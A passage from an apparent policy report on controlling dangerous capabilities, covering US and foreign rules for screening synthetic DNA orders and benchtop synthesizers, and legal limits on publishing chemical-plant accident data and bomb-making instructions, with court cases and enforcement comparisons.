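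Suppliers would probably make more consistent decisions if they all used the same database. But a stolen copy could do harm, as with New York's planned library of gun files. When the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research group, held workshops with the industry in 2024, participants could not agree on how to balance access to such a database against its security. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) also lists unanswered questions about who would choose the database's contents and pay for its upkeep.

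The first real pressure on suppliers came in April 2024. On President Biden's instructions, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a framework under which recipients of federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier had to declare publicly or to its customers that it complied, carry out both checks, report illegitimate orders, keep records and protect its data. It could still ignore the framework, but it would lose its federally funded customers. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that 75% of life sciences research was federally funded.

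The framework relied on suppliers' unverified statements about their screening. Biden's order had also directed one federal agency to develop technical standards and another to design stress tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under OSTP's September 2024 revisions (OSTP, 2024), the requirement for researchers was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed a new order that required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance. The agencies were supposed to issue new funding rules by August 2025 and a plan for privately funded buyers by November, but they missed both deadlines.

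Epstein and colleagues found that some academic researchers were confused about which rules still applied. The 2023 guidance appeared to remain in effect, but some thought the 2024 framework had cancelled it before being cancelled itself. The government had still not issued a replacement by mid-June 2026. It had taken more than seventeen years to adopt the funding requirement that the advisory board recommended in 2006, and the requirement lasted just over a year on paper.

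### Why some firms screened and others did not

Consortium members share a database of regulated pathogens, so a new supplier does not have to build its own. They also exchange advice. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), written from the member company Twist Bioscience, explains that each firm alerts the others to any order that causes significant concern. This makes it harder for a customer refused by one member to buy from another.

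Screening also protects the supplier. Some sequences are subject to export controls or other federal rules, so a firm that sells them to the wrong person can break the law even though screening is voluntary. Suppliers know that a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would hurt business across the whole industry.

The main reason not to screen is cost. Acelas and colleagues report estimates for orders of gene-length DNA, drawn from a British cost-benefit analysis.

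| Check | Average cost per order | Cost per flagged order |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | £0.10 | £0.53 |
| Customer | £0.95 | £73 |

The software check is cheap, and most of the money pays for people to investigate customers. If the two columns cover the same mix of orders, suppliers flag at most about one order in 77, because a higher rate would raise the average cost of the customer check above £0.95.

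Screening costs an average of about £1 per order, and this cost has stayed relatively fixed while the price of DNA has been falling. At an invented price of £100 per order, screening takes about 1% of the revenue. If competition cuts the price to £20, it takes about 5%. Diggans and Leproust argue that the economics strongly discourage screening at firms with thin margins or few orders.

Most of the established consortium members that Kane and Parker interviewed noticed the cost of screening, and many considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. But firms willing to discuss their security with researchers are probably among the most careful. The three non-members in the study did specialised work and thought the consortium's protocol did not apply to it.

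A firm that screens may also lose customers who want their DNA quickly and without questions. It also cannot easily prove that its checks are better than a rival's. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that there is no agreed way to verify whether a supplier screens effectively. A careless supplier can therefore make the same claims as a careful one while avoiding the cost.

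This helps explain why many suppliers want the government to make screening compulsory, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports. A mandate would impose the cost on their competitors too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a mandate could also entrench the largest firms, which can absorb the work more easily.

Cheaper tools could help smaller firms. Several screening programs are now free, but someone still has to investigate the customers behind flagged orders. In a trial by Acelas and colleagues, gathering public information about a customer and deciding what to do with the order cost $14.04 when a person did both, and $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information and a person decided. These figures exclude any later correspondence with the customer, which may partly explain why they are so far below £73.

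### How much of the market the checks covered

The consortium's best-known figure is its market share, which it put at about 80% of world capacity in 2009, when it had five members. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) also reports an estimate of about 80%, after years of growth in the industry. Both estimates come from the consortium, and EBRC adds that nobody knows what percentage of commercially made DNA is screened.

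Screening looks less common when measured by the number of firms. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, counted more than 700 known suppliers worldwide and found public evidence of screening at only a small fraction of them, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. IFP's count of suppliers is much lower, at roughly 200, probably because it included only suppliers of gene-length DNA.

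The difference between the share of capacity and the share of firms matters because a customer refused by one firm can try another. If ten large firms made 80% of the DNA and ninety small firms made the rest, screening by the large firms alone would cover most of the DNA but leave ninety suppliers that don't screen. IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, a standard that the consortium's 80% of capacity does not meet.

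Voluntary screening extended beyond the United States and Europe. China had no national screening policy, but Mehta and Hopkins note that two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, joined the consortium and declared that they screen. Access to American customers gives foreign firms a reason to screen. Screening among smaller suppliers was still inconsistent in 2024.

Membership also did not guarantee effective screening. The consortium tested each firm's screening system when it joined but did not require later tests. Of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed, seven evaluated their own procedures regularly or at random. Some of the others relied on staff to notice errors while reviewing flagged orders, which can reveal false positives but not dangerous orders that the software missed.

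Epstein and colleagues summarise outside researchers' tests of the system. In published tests, many suppliers filled orders they should have questioned. Other researchers found that some screening software was weak against AI-designed sequences, and developers later improved it. The consortium called the best-known test of suppliers misleading and said its members had carried out both checks correctly. There was no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

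### Enforcement and the missing count of attacks

On several of the six questions, DNA suppliers are easier to control than publishers of gun files, because they know their customers, make each order from scratch and sell a material rather than a design. But customers can pass DNA on after delivery, so HHS recommends that laboratories record transfers of sequences of concern.

The federal policy's legal weakness was that it was easy to undo. The Biden administration attached a condition to research grants, so it did not have to persuade Congress to regulate the industry. But the framework rested on a presidential order, so the next president could also remove it without Congress.

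It is impossible to say whether screening reduced harm, because there is no public count of prevented attacks. Reports to the police are a poor substitute. Only four of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed were certain that their procedures called for reporting suspicious orders to the FBI. Many had never seen an order worth reporting, and those that had made reports had made only one or two. So few reports could mean that would-be attackers rarely order DNA, that screening deters them, or that suppliers do not recognise them.

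The consortium could publish how many orders its members refuse and why. That would show how often the checks change a decision, but not how much misuse they prevent, because a refused customer may be an honest researcher with poor paperwork, and anyone deterred by screening never places an order.

Economists can only model the benefit of screening. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that voluntary screening would be worth €193 million a year to Europe, a funding requirement €1.1 billion and a mandate €4.6 billion. The ranking is plausible because each stricter policy would leave fewer suppliers that don't screen. The amounts are much less certain because they depend on how often people would attempt a biological attack and how much damage the attacks would do.

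## The 2026 US policy on DNA suppliers and benchtop synthesizers

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI notes that it came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's May 2025 order. The policy still works through research funding, but a federal agency will now test whether the screening is effective, and laboratories that break the rules can lose their grants. Benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that has not passed a check.

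### Who has to comply

Under the policy, everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from companies the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". The requirement also covers subrecipients, such as a college that carries out part of a larger university's project.

No company has to become one, but a supplier that doesn't will lose its federally funded customers.

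To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, to a verified screener. A verified screener is a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked against its own standards. The supplier must also verify its customers' identities, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep its screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years.

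Companies can meet these duties jointly, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research training provider CITI Program. A small supplier could therefore pay another firm to screen its orders instead of building its own system. Mehta and Hopkins had recommended expanding the third-party screening industry. Outsourcing should ease their worry that a mandate would favour the largest suppliers, although a small firm would still have to deal with customers whose orders were flagged.

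The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of certified suppliers. A public list makes compliance simple for a university's purchasing office, but it also reduces attackers' uncertainty about which suppliers screen, which is a deterrent. IFP's comparison with hidden car trackers depends on that uncertainty. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, include it among their four goals for 2030. Some uncertainty will remain, because suppliers not on the list may screen anyway.

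### How an order would pass through the system

Suppose the vaccine laboratory from the previous section has a federal grant and orders its viral gene in late 2027. The university first confirms that the supplier is on the HHS list. The supplier checks who the customer is and submits the sequence to its verified screener, which flags the gene. NIST maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it, so every verified screener should be checking for the same sequences.

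The screener then reports the flagged order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Meanwhile, the supplier asks the laboratory about its research. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the supplier files its own report. Otherwise, it can ship the gene, and it keeps the paperwork until at least late 2035. Investigators could use those records after an incident to find out who ordered the DNA, much as they could use the serial number on a gun.

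Direct reporting could produce far more reports than the old system, under which no supplier that Kane and Parker interviewed had made more than one or two. If suppliers flag one order in 77, the highest rate consistent with the British cost figures, a company that fills 100,000 orders a year would file about 1,300 reports annually, nearly all of them about honest researchers. The true number may be quite different, because the British figures cover only gene-length DNA and the new rule also covers much shorter pieces.

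The FBI could not investigate that many reports closely. NIST is supposed to standardise the timing and procedure for reports. If its procedures separate routine matches from worrying ones, the government could notice a customer whom several suppliers had flagged, as Church's proposed clearinghouse was meant to do.

### From suppliers' statements to NIST's tests

The 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* offered a sample form for these statements and a list of companies that had made them.

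| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of screening | The supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screener and runs trial attacks |
| List of suppliers | A university centre listed those that said they complied | HHS lists those that qualify |
| Reports | Suppliers reported suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturers screened buyers and sequences | The machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |

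A supplier's statement could be honest but wrong. EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* notes that companies lack tools to evaluate their own screening. A firm could buy a screening program, run it on every order and still not know how many dangerous sequences it missed.

NIST will write the standards, verify screeners against them, and run trial attacks on both screeners and suppliers. Both need testing because a screener may miss a sequence of concern, and a supplier's staff may accept a customer's poor explanation even if their screener is excellent. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* article.

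NIST's standards will have to limit both missed sequences of concern and false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that NIST gives two programs the same 1,000 test orders, 100 of which contain a sequence of concern. The first program flags 99 of the 100, along with 90 harmless orders. The second flags 95, along with 9 harmless orders. The second program misses four more dangerous orders but wastes far less of suppliers' and researchers' time. A standard that counted only missed sequences would favour the first program, and would rate a program that flagged every order even higher.

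The size of the test matters too. A program that misses 3% of dangerous sequences would still catch every one in a test of 100 about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that a program misses fewer than 1%, NIST would need to see it catch all of about 300 test sequences.

Monrad and colleagues suggest that by 2030, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic trial attacks. They also warn that many current screening methods need updating because of advances in AI and biology. A certificate based on one test could therefore go out of date quickly, and so could the consortium's entry tests.

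### What a violation can cost

A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. According to NTI, a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy also makes compliance part of the government's payment decisions for the purposes of the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A false statement generally breaks that law only if it matters to the government's decision to pay, so the policy makes it easier to sue an institution that knowingly takes grant money while breaking the rules. The government can recover three times its loss. Private whistleblowers can also sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money, so a laboratory employee who knew about an improper purchase would have a financial reason to report it.

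Most of the people who face these penalties are buyers who mean no harm, like the customers of a 3D printer shop. But a university is easier to supervise than a hobbyist because it has a purchasing office, biosafety staff, and grants it cannot afford to lose. Many universities will probably stop researchers from ordering DNA on their own and send every purchase through an approved system. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

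Officials may be reluctant to impose the maximum penalty because it is so severe. Cutting off a whole university because one student bought from the wrong supplier would stop a lot of unrelated research. A smaller penalty that agencies were willing to impose regularly might do more to change behaviour.

### Benchtop synthesizers that refuse jobs

The policy also requires an outside check on DNA that laboratories make themselves. A benchtop synthesizer must not run a job until a verified screener has authorised it. The machine can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

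The 2024 framework already required manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers to check who was buying a machine, screen sequences, keep records, report doubtful orders, protect their data, and declare that they were doing all this (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The new policy requires the machine itself to refuse, and has NIST test the system that makes the decision.

New York and California want 3D printers to do much the same with gun parts, but the rule is easier to apply to DNA. Far fewer companies make benchtop synthesizers than 3D printers, and most of the buyers are professional laboratories. Many of those laboratories, unlike most owners of 3D printers, depend on federal grants, so the government can attach conditions to the grants without passing a new law.

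DNA screeners also have a clearer idea of what to look for. NIST will maintain a single official list for DNA, while New York has yet to build its library of gun files. A pipe can happen to have nearly the same shape as a gun part, but a long stretch of DNA is very unlikely to match a virus's by chance. False positives still occur, partly because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. A laboratory whose order is wrongly flagged can usually document its research, while a person printing a wall hook has nothing comparable to show.

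However, the list is less settled than a list of banned serial numbers would be. All screeners who use it will get the same answer, but scientists will keep finding reasons to change it.

The policy applies only to new synthesizers, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science*. Machines already in laboratories are therefore a problem, as existing printers are. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require them to, according to 王. Unless the offer is generous, an owner has little reason to replace a working machine with one that needs permission for every job.

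Earlier federal advice suggested another way to reach those owners. Some synthesizers use chemicals, called reagents, that only their manufacturer sells. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a recommendation that manufacturers sell these only to legitimate users, even if nobody checked the user when the machine was first sold. Manufacturers were also supposed to track machines that changed hands. Restricting reagent sales would shift control from the machine to its supplies, and would work for as long as the machine depended on its maker for them. It wouldn't work for most 3D printers, because they use plastic that many companies sell.

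Few people seem to be working on securing benchtop machines. Monrad and colleagues consider this work necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody does it full-time. They were trying to recruit someone at the time, so they may have had a reason to emphasize the gap, but a major funder in such a small field is well placed to know.

### The timetable and NIST's budget

The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it should be fully in effect by about October 11, 2027. The 2024 framework no longer applies, but the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance do until the new policy is fully in effect, according to CITI Program. This should help researchers who were unsure whether any guidance still applied.

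Several steps have to happen in order before then. NIST must write its standards before it can verify a screener, suppliers need a verified screener before they can qualify, and universities need certified suppliers before they can buy under the new rules. If NIST takes nine months to write the standards, about two months will remain for the other steps. If NIST finishes late, the government would have to postpone the purchasing rule or leave laboratories with too few places to buy DNA.

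NIST had already listed standards, databases and tools among the things that screening needs on its project page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. But NTI points out that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told *Science* that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. The change from statements to tests depends on that money. If NIST could afford to write standards but not to run trial attacks, suppliers would again be largely vouching for themselves.

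### Private buyers and the next president

The policy calls for agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no details on how to do this and no enforcement. The policy therefore still does not cover private buyers.

Some private buyers will be screened anyway. A supplier that sells to both universities and private companies may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems. Esvelt hopes the policy will push the industry in that direction and make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen every order. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole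 US market.

The share of suppliers that screen matters more here than the share of DNA that is screened, and Monrad and colleagues want the share of suppliers to exceed 80% by 2030. The policy will probably lead firms that want university customers to screen, though many of them already did. It has the least effect on firms that sell cheaply to customers who prefer not to answer questions.

A future president could also revoke the policy, as Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 framework. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, about 15 months after the policy takes full effect. The government must also review the policy at least every four years. A supplier deciding whether to invest in new screening systems has to consider that the requirement might not last long enough to justify the cost. This concern may be weaker for universities, which must comply while the policy is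 in force.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because synthetic DNA is only one way to obtain or alter a dangerous organism. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, whereas screening can only help against misuse.

### The bills in Congress

Legislation could cover private buyers and would be harder to undo. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were before Congress when the White House issued its policy.

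The Senate bill appears to be the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen, whoever funds the buyer. Auditors would check suppliers and run trial attacks on them. The bill would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers. Another bipartisan proposal, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, focuses on NIST's role. Putting that role in statute would make it harder for a president to remove, although Congress would still have to fund it each year.

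NTI sees strengths in both S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred bill would cover suppliers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, twice as often as the White House policy requires. NIST, which is part of the department, would test screeners on AI-designed sequences, among other things.

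NTI hopes Congress will pass such a law early in its next session, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then expires, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress passed the combined bill in the spring of 2027, the Commerce Department could take until the spring of 2028 to write the rules. By then NIST should have several months of experience with the White House policy, and Congress would be extending a working system to private buyers instead of designing a new one. A failure at NIST would hurt the bill, which relies on the same agency.

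### European and British measures

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory for suppliers in the European Union. Under such a law, a privately funded company would face the same checks as a university. A mandate of this kind had the largest estimated benefit of the options in RAND Europe's model. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it.

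The United Kingdom published screening guidance for suppliers and users on October 8, 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Like the American guidance of 2010 and 2023, it is voluntary, so a British supplier can ignore it without breaking the law.

The American policy may affect suppliers in these countries before their own governments do. Gronvall notes that it has no force outside the United States, but foreign companies will have to meet its conditions if they want to sell to American grant holders. Mehta and Hopkins argue that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. They also recommend aligning American rules with international standards. Without alignment, a German firm might have to pass one screening test for its American customers and another for its European ones, and a small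 firm might serve only the market with the easier test.

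## Legal limits on publishing dangerous chemical information

The rules on synthetic DNA cover the molecules but not published sequences. For explosives and hazardous chemicals, legislators have also tried to restrict the information itself. A 1999 US law limits who may see certain data about accidents at chemical plants, and another US law punishes people who teach bomb-making to further a crime. A 2000 British law goes further, making it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information useful to terrorists.

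### Worst-case accident data

American plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. The plan includes an estimate of how far the damage could spread in a worst-case accident, which can help firefighters and neighbours prepare but could also help an attacker choose a target.

In August 1999 the US Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempts these estimates from freedom-of-information requests. The Act required the president to weigh the risk of terrorism against the pressure that publicity puts on plants to prevent accidents, and then to write rules on access. Those rules appear in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR) under *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*. Together,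 the Act and the rules give different people different amounts of data.

| Who is asking | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Anyone online | Whether an address might be in a danger zone, and some of the assumptions behind the estimates, such as wind speed |
| Anyone with government photo ID | Paper copies of the estimates for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country |
| Anyone who shows where they live or work | Paper copies for every plant that could affect that area |
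| State and local emergency officials | Estimates for plants in their state, and for others on request, for official use |
| Approved researchers | Estimates with the plants' names, which they may not pass on |

The government set up 55 reading rooms for the paper copies, according to EPA. At nearly all of the rooms that EPA runs, visitors must book several days ahead so that staff can have the documents printed, as EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* explains. Visitors sign in and can read and take notes, but may not photocopy or remove the documents.

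The Act binds only officials, their contractors, emergency planners and approved researchers. If they wilfully break it, they face fines of up to $1 million a year, but not prison. It does not stop an ordinary visitor from publishing notes. Officials may tell residents what an estimate contains, as long as they don't hand over that part of the plan or EPA's database. A plant may also publish its own estimate.

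The Act therefore protects the complete collection much better than the facts about any one plant. A visitor using the national quota could take notes on only 120 of the thousands of plants each year. The Justice Department gave a reason for this approach in 2000, when it found that combining data that was already public could help criminals identify targets, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

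### The dispute over public access

More than 177 million Americans live in the worst-case zone of at least one plant, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice. People who don't know about a nearby plant can't plan for a leak or ask the owners to make the plant safer. EDGI (2026), a network that studies environmental data, argues that EPA's plans to limit public information put plant workers, first responders and neighbours at unnecessary risk. In 2024, EPA itself cited research showing that well-informed communities were better prepared for accidents.

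The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replies that too much transparency can undermine national security. But in 2024 EPA cited two studies showing that public information had not contributed to deliberate attacks, and that the industries now covered by the programme had not suffered any since the 1970s.

Much of the argument concerns the rest of each plan, such as the names of the chemicals and the plant's accident history, which the 1999 Act does not restrict. EPA nonetheless limited access to it for years and has changed its policy several times:

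- In 2017 it required plants to give such information to anyone who asked.
- In 2019 it dropped the requirement, citing the Justice Department's assessment.
- In 2024 it restored the requirement for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90% of worst-case toxic releases. It also put most of the unrestricted data online in a searchable tool with a map.
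- In April 2025 it took the tool down, after chemical industry lobbyists had demanded this, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025).
- In February 2026 it proposed to bring the tool back without the map, and to let people search only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer residents' requests, which EPA had estimated would cost them $12.8 million a year.

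The tool was still offline in July 2026, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, while the agency reviewed public comments on the proposal. EDGI complained that removing the information had made it harder for the public to comment.

EPA acknowledges in its proposal that reading rooms are few and generally far from the communities at risk. It suggests that people who want to know more could ask their local emergency planning committee, but by its own count, about a third of these committees are inactive or have an unknown status.

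Removing the map would probably do little for security, because anyone who knows a plant's name can find it on an ordinary map. But residents could miss a plant they had never heard of across the county line, because they would have to think of searching the neighboring county.

The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters asked EPA to restore the tool soon after it disappeared (*Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool*, 2025). The coalition then built a replacement, a public map showing how close the plants are to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. An older copy of EPA's database has also survived. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that the *Houston Chronicle* and the University of Missouri saved it in 2016, but that nobody has updated it since April 2018.

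Gun files circulated in much the same way after the State Department acted in 2013. Unlike a working gun file, which remains useful, plant data goes out of date because owners change their equipment and chemicals. EPA can still limit what people know by controlling new data, even if it can't recall old copies.

### Teaching someone who plans a crime

Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress took four years to pass a law in response, partly because of concerns about free speech. In the meantime, the Justice Department reported that bomb-making manuals were easy to find and that criminals would keep using them. But it said Congress could fill gaps in existing law without violating the First Amendment.

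The resulting statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers information on making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It applies to companies as well as individuals and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker intended the information to be used for a crime, or knew that a particular recipient intended to use it for one. They don't have to prove that anybody built a weapon.

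The case of Christopher Arthur, who sold manuals on "wartime tactics" online, shows how prosecutors can prove such knowledge. According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur* (2025), the FBI found six of the manuals at a customer's home in 2020, along with live bombs that matched Arthur's instructions. The FBI then sent an informant, who told Arthur that federal agents had come to the informant's house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house against them, including with explosives.

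The jury heard a recording of the lesson and took two hours to convict. A judge sentenced Arthur to 20 years for the lesson and five more for a weapons offence. Prosecutors based the teaching charge on the lesson, not on the manuals, although a customer had apparently followed one of them. The manuals went to a general audience and told readers not to hurt the innocent, so prosecutors would have had a harder time proving what Arthur knew about any one buyer.

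Prosecutors have relied on undercover work in other cases. Jarrett Smith, a soldier, shared instructions for explosives with an undercover federal agent, Fox News reported. He pleaded guilty to two counts, so no jury had to decide what he intended. He was sentenced to 30 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Fort Riley Soldier Sentenced For Distributing Info on Napalm, IEDs*.

Michail Chkhikvishvili, the leader of a neo-Nazi group, made his intent much plainer. He urged an undercover FBI employee to poison Jewish children in Brooklyn and sent manuals on how to make poisons. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years for soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for bombs and poison. (The Justice Department's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes* does not say which statute the second charge came under.)

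In all three cases the best evidence was a conversation with someone working for the police. Investigators won't have such a conversation when somebody posts a manual without comment. The knowledge offence seems especially hard to use. Arthur's lawyer acknowledged that the case was one of the first prosecutions under it in 26 years.

The Fourth Circuit suggested that the intent offence fits publication to a wide audience better, since it does not require a particular recipient. But prosecutors would still need evidence of what the publisher intended.

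The court also compared Arthur's lesson to handing over finished explosives, because either would give the criminal the means to act. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's finding that anyone could get instructions elsewhere. But a tutor, unlike a manual, can answer questions and adapt the advice to the student's plan.

### Possessing useful information

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The offence does not require a criminal plan, so a man who keeps a bomb manual out of curiosity can be guilty even if he has no materials, target or accomplices.

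The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, explained the limits of the offence in *R v G* (2009). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he had the document and knew what kind of information it contained, but not that he had a terrorist purpose. The information must also be of a kind that calls for an explanation, so the offence does not cover information that many people use every day. One defendant said he had collected the material to provoke prison staff. The Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse.

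Parliament later amended the *Terrorism Act 2000* to list some valid excuses. These include journalism, academic research, and cases where a person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information. The list is not exhaustive. Once a defendant produces evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. That helps a genuine researcher at trial, but it doesn't prevent an arrest or the seizure of a computer.

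British prosecutors have used the offence regularly. In 2012/13 they tried nine people for it and won convictions against eight, according to Lisburn Today's *'Collection of information' charge is a top tool for counter-terrorists*. No other offence in terrorism legislation led to more trials that year. Over the previous decade, only the offence of preparing terrorist acts had led to more convictions.

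These figures are old, but they suggest that possession is much easier to prove than knowledge of another person's plans. They don't show how many of the eight would have hurt anybody. Some may have been preparing an attack and others only collecting extremist material, and a conviction under section 58 doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why US courts rarely allow more

Congress could not easily copy section 58. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Courts treat help with a specific crime differently, which is why the bomb-teaching law has survived. In the Al-Timimi case, Judge Wynn limited punishable speech to a "narrow and well-defined category" (opinion excerpted in the Federal Judicial Center's *Acquittal on Appeal*, 2026).

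The US government's best-known attempt to block publication of technical information ended without a lasting precedent. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and wrote the article from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it.

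Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical and no statute had authorised the government to stop their publication. He also compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly blocking the article would seriously restrict free speech, but wrongly releasing it could help bring about nuclear war. (The Fifth Circuit later reasoned similarly about gun files that nobody could recall.)

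The magazine appealed, but in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional. The order had blocked the article for about six months but had not stopped other people from working out the same facts.

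The Fourth Circuit ruled against a publisher in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), but the facts were unusual. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, and the victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders. To get an early ruling on free speech, Paladin agreed that the court could assume it had intended criminals to use the book for murder. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect a publisher with that intent, and sent the case to trial.

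Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, though copies of the text later appeared online. Few publishers would make the same concession. The court also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability where a publisher merely knows or could foresee that someone might misuse the information. The Fourth Circuit quoted this warning in Arthur's case. A publisher who sells a chemistry manual and regrets its misuse is therefore in a much stronger position than Paladin was.

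### How enforceable the three laws are

| Question | US reading rooms | US ban on teaching with intent or knowledge | UK possession offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties must comply? | Officials, planners and approved researchers | Anyone who teaches or publishes | Anyone who might keep a copy |
| Can people copy the information at no cost? | Not in the room, but visitors can share their notes | Yes | Yes, but each new holder risks prosecution |
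| Can the controller see the user? | Yes, by photo ID or proof of address, and a sign-in sheet | Usually only through an informant or undercover agent | Usually only after a search |
| Can anyone test compliance? | Yes, by visiting a room | Partly, through undercover requests | Partly, by searching devices |
| Does the law allow it? | Yes, since the government is restricting its own records | Yes, according to the Fourth Circuit | Yes in Britain, probably not in the United States |
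| Did anyone measure an effect on harm? | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The reading rooms are the easiest of these controls to enforce because the government holds the documents and decides how to release them. EPA's figures cannot show whether the rooms have reduced attacks, because the industries had suffered no deliberate attacks in the two decades before the law. It would be easier to find out whether restricting the data has made communities less prepared. Researchers could ask people near similar plants what they would do in a leak, and compare the answers of those who had seen the data with the answers of those who had not.

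A conviction under the bomb-teaching law removes a willing teacher, but the student may find another teacher or a manual. The undercover cases involved no real student. Investigators may well have prevented later attacks by other people, but nobody can count them.

### A machine with no intent of its own

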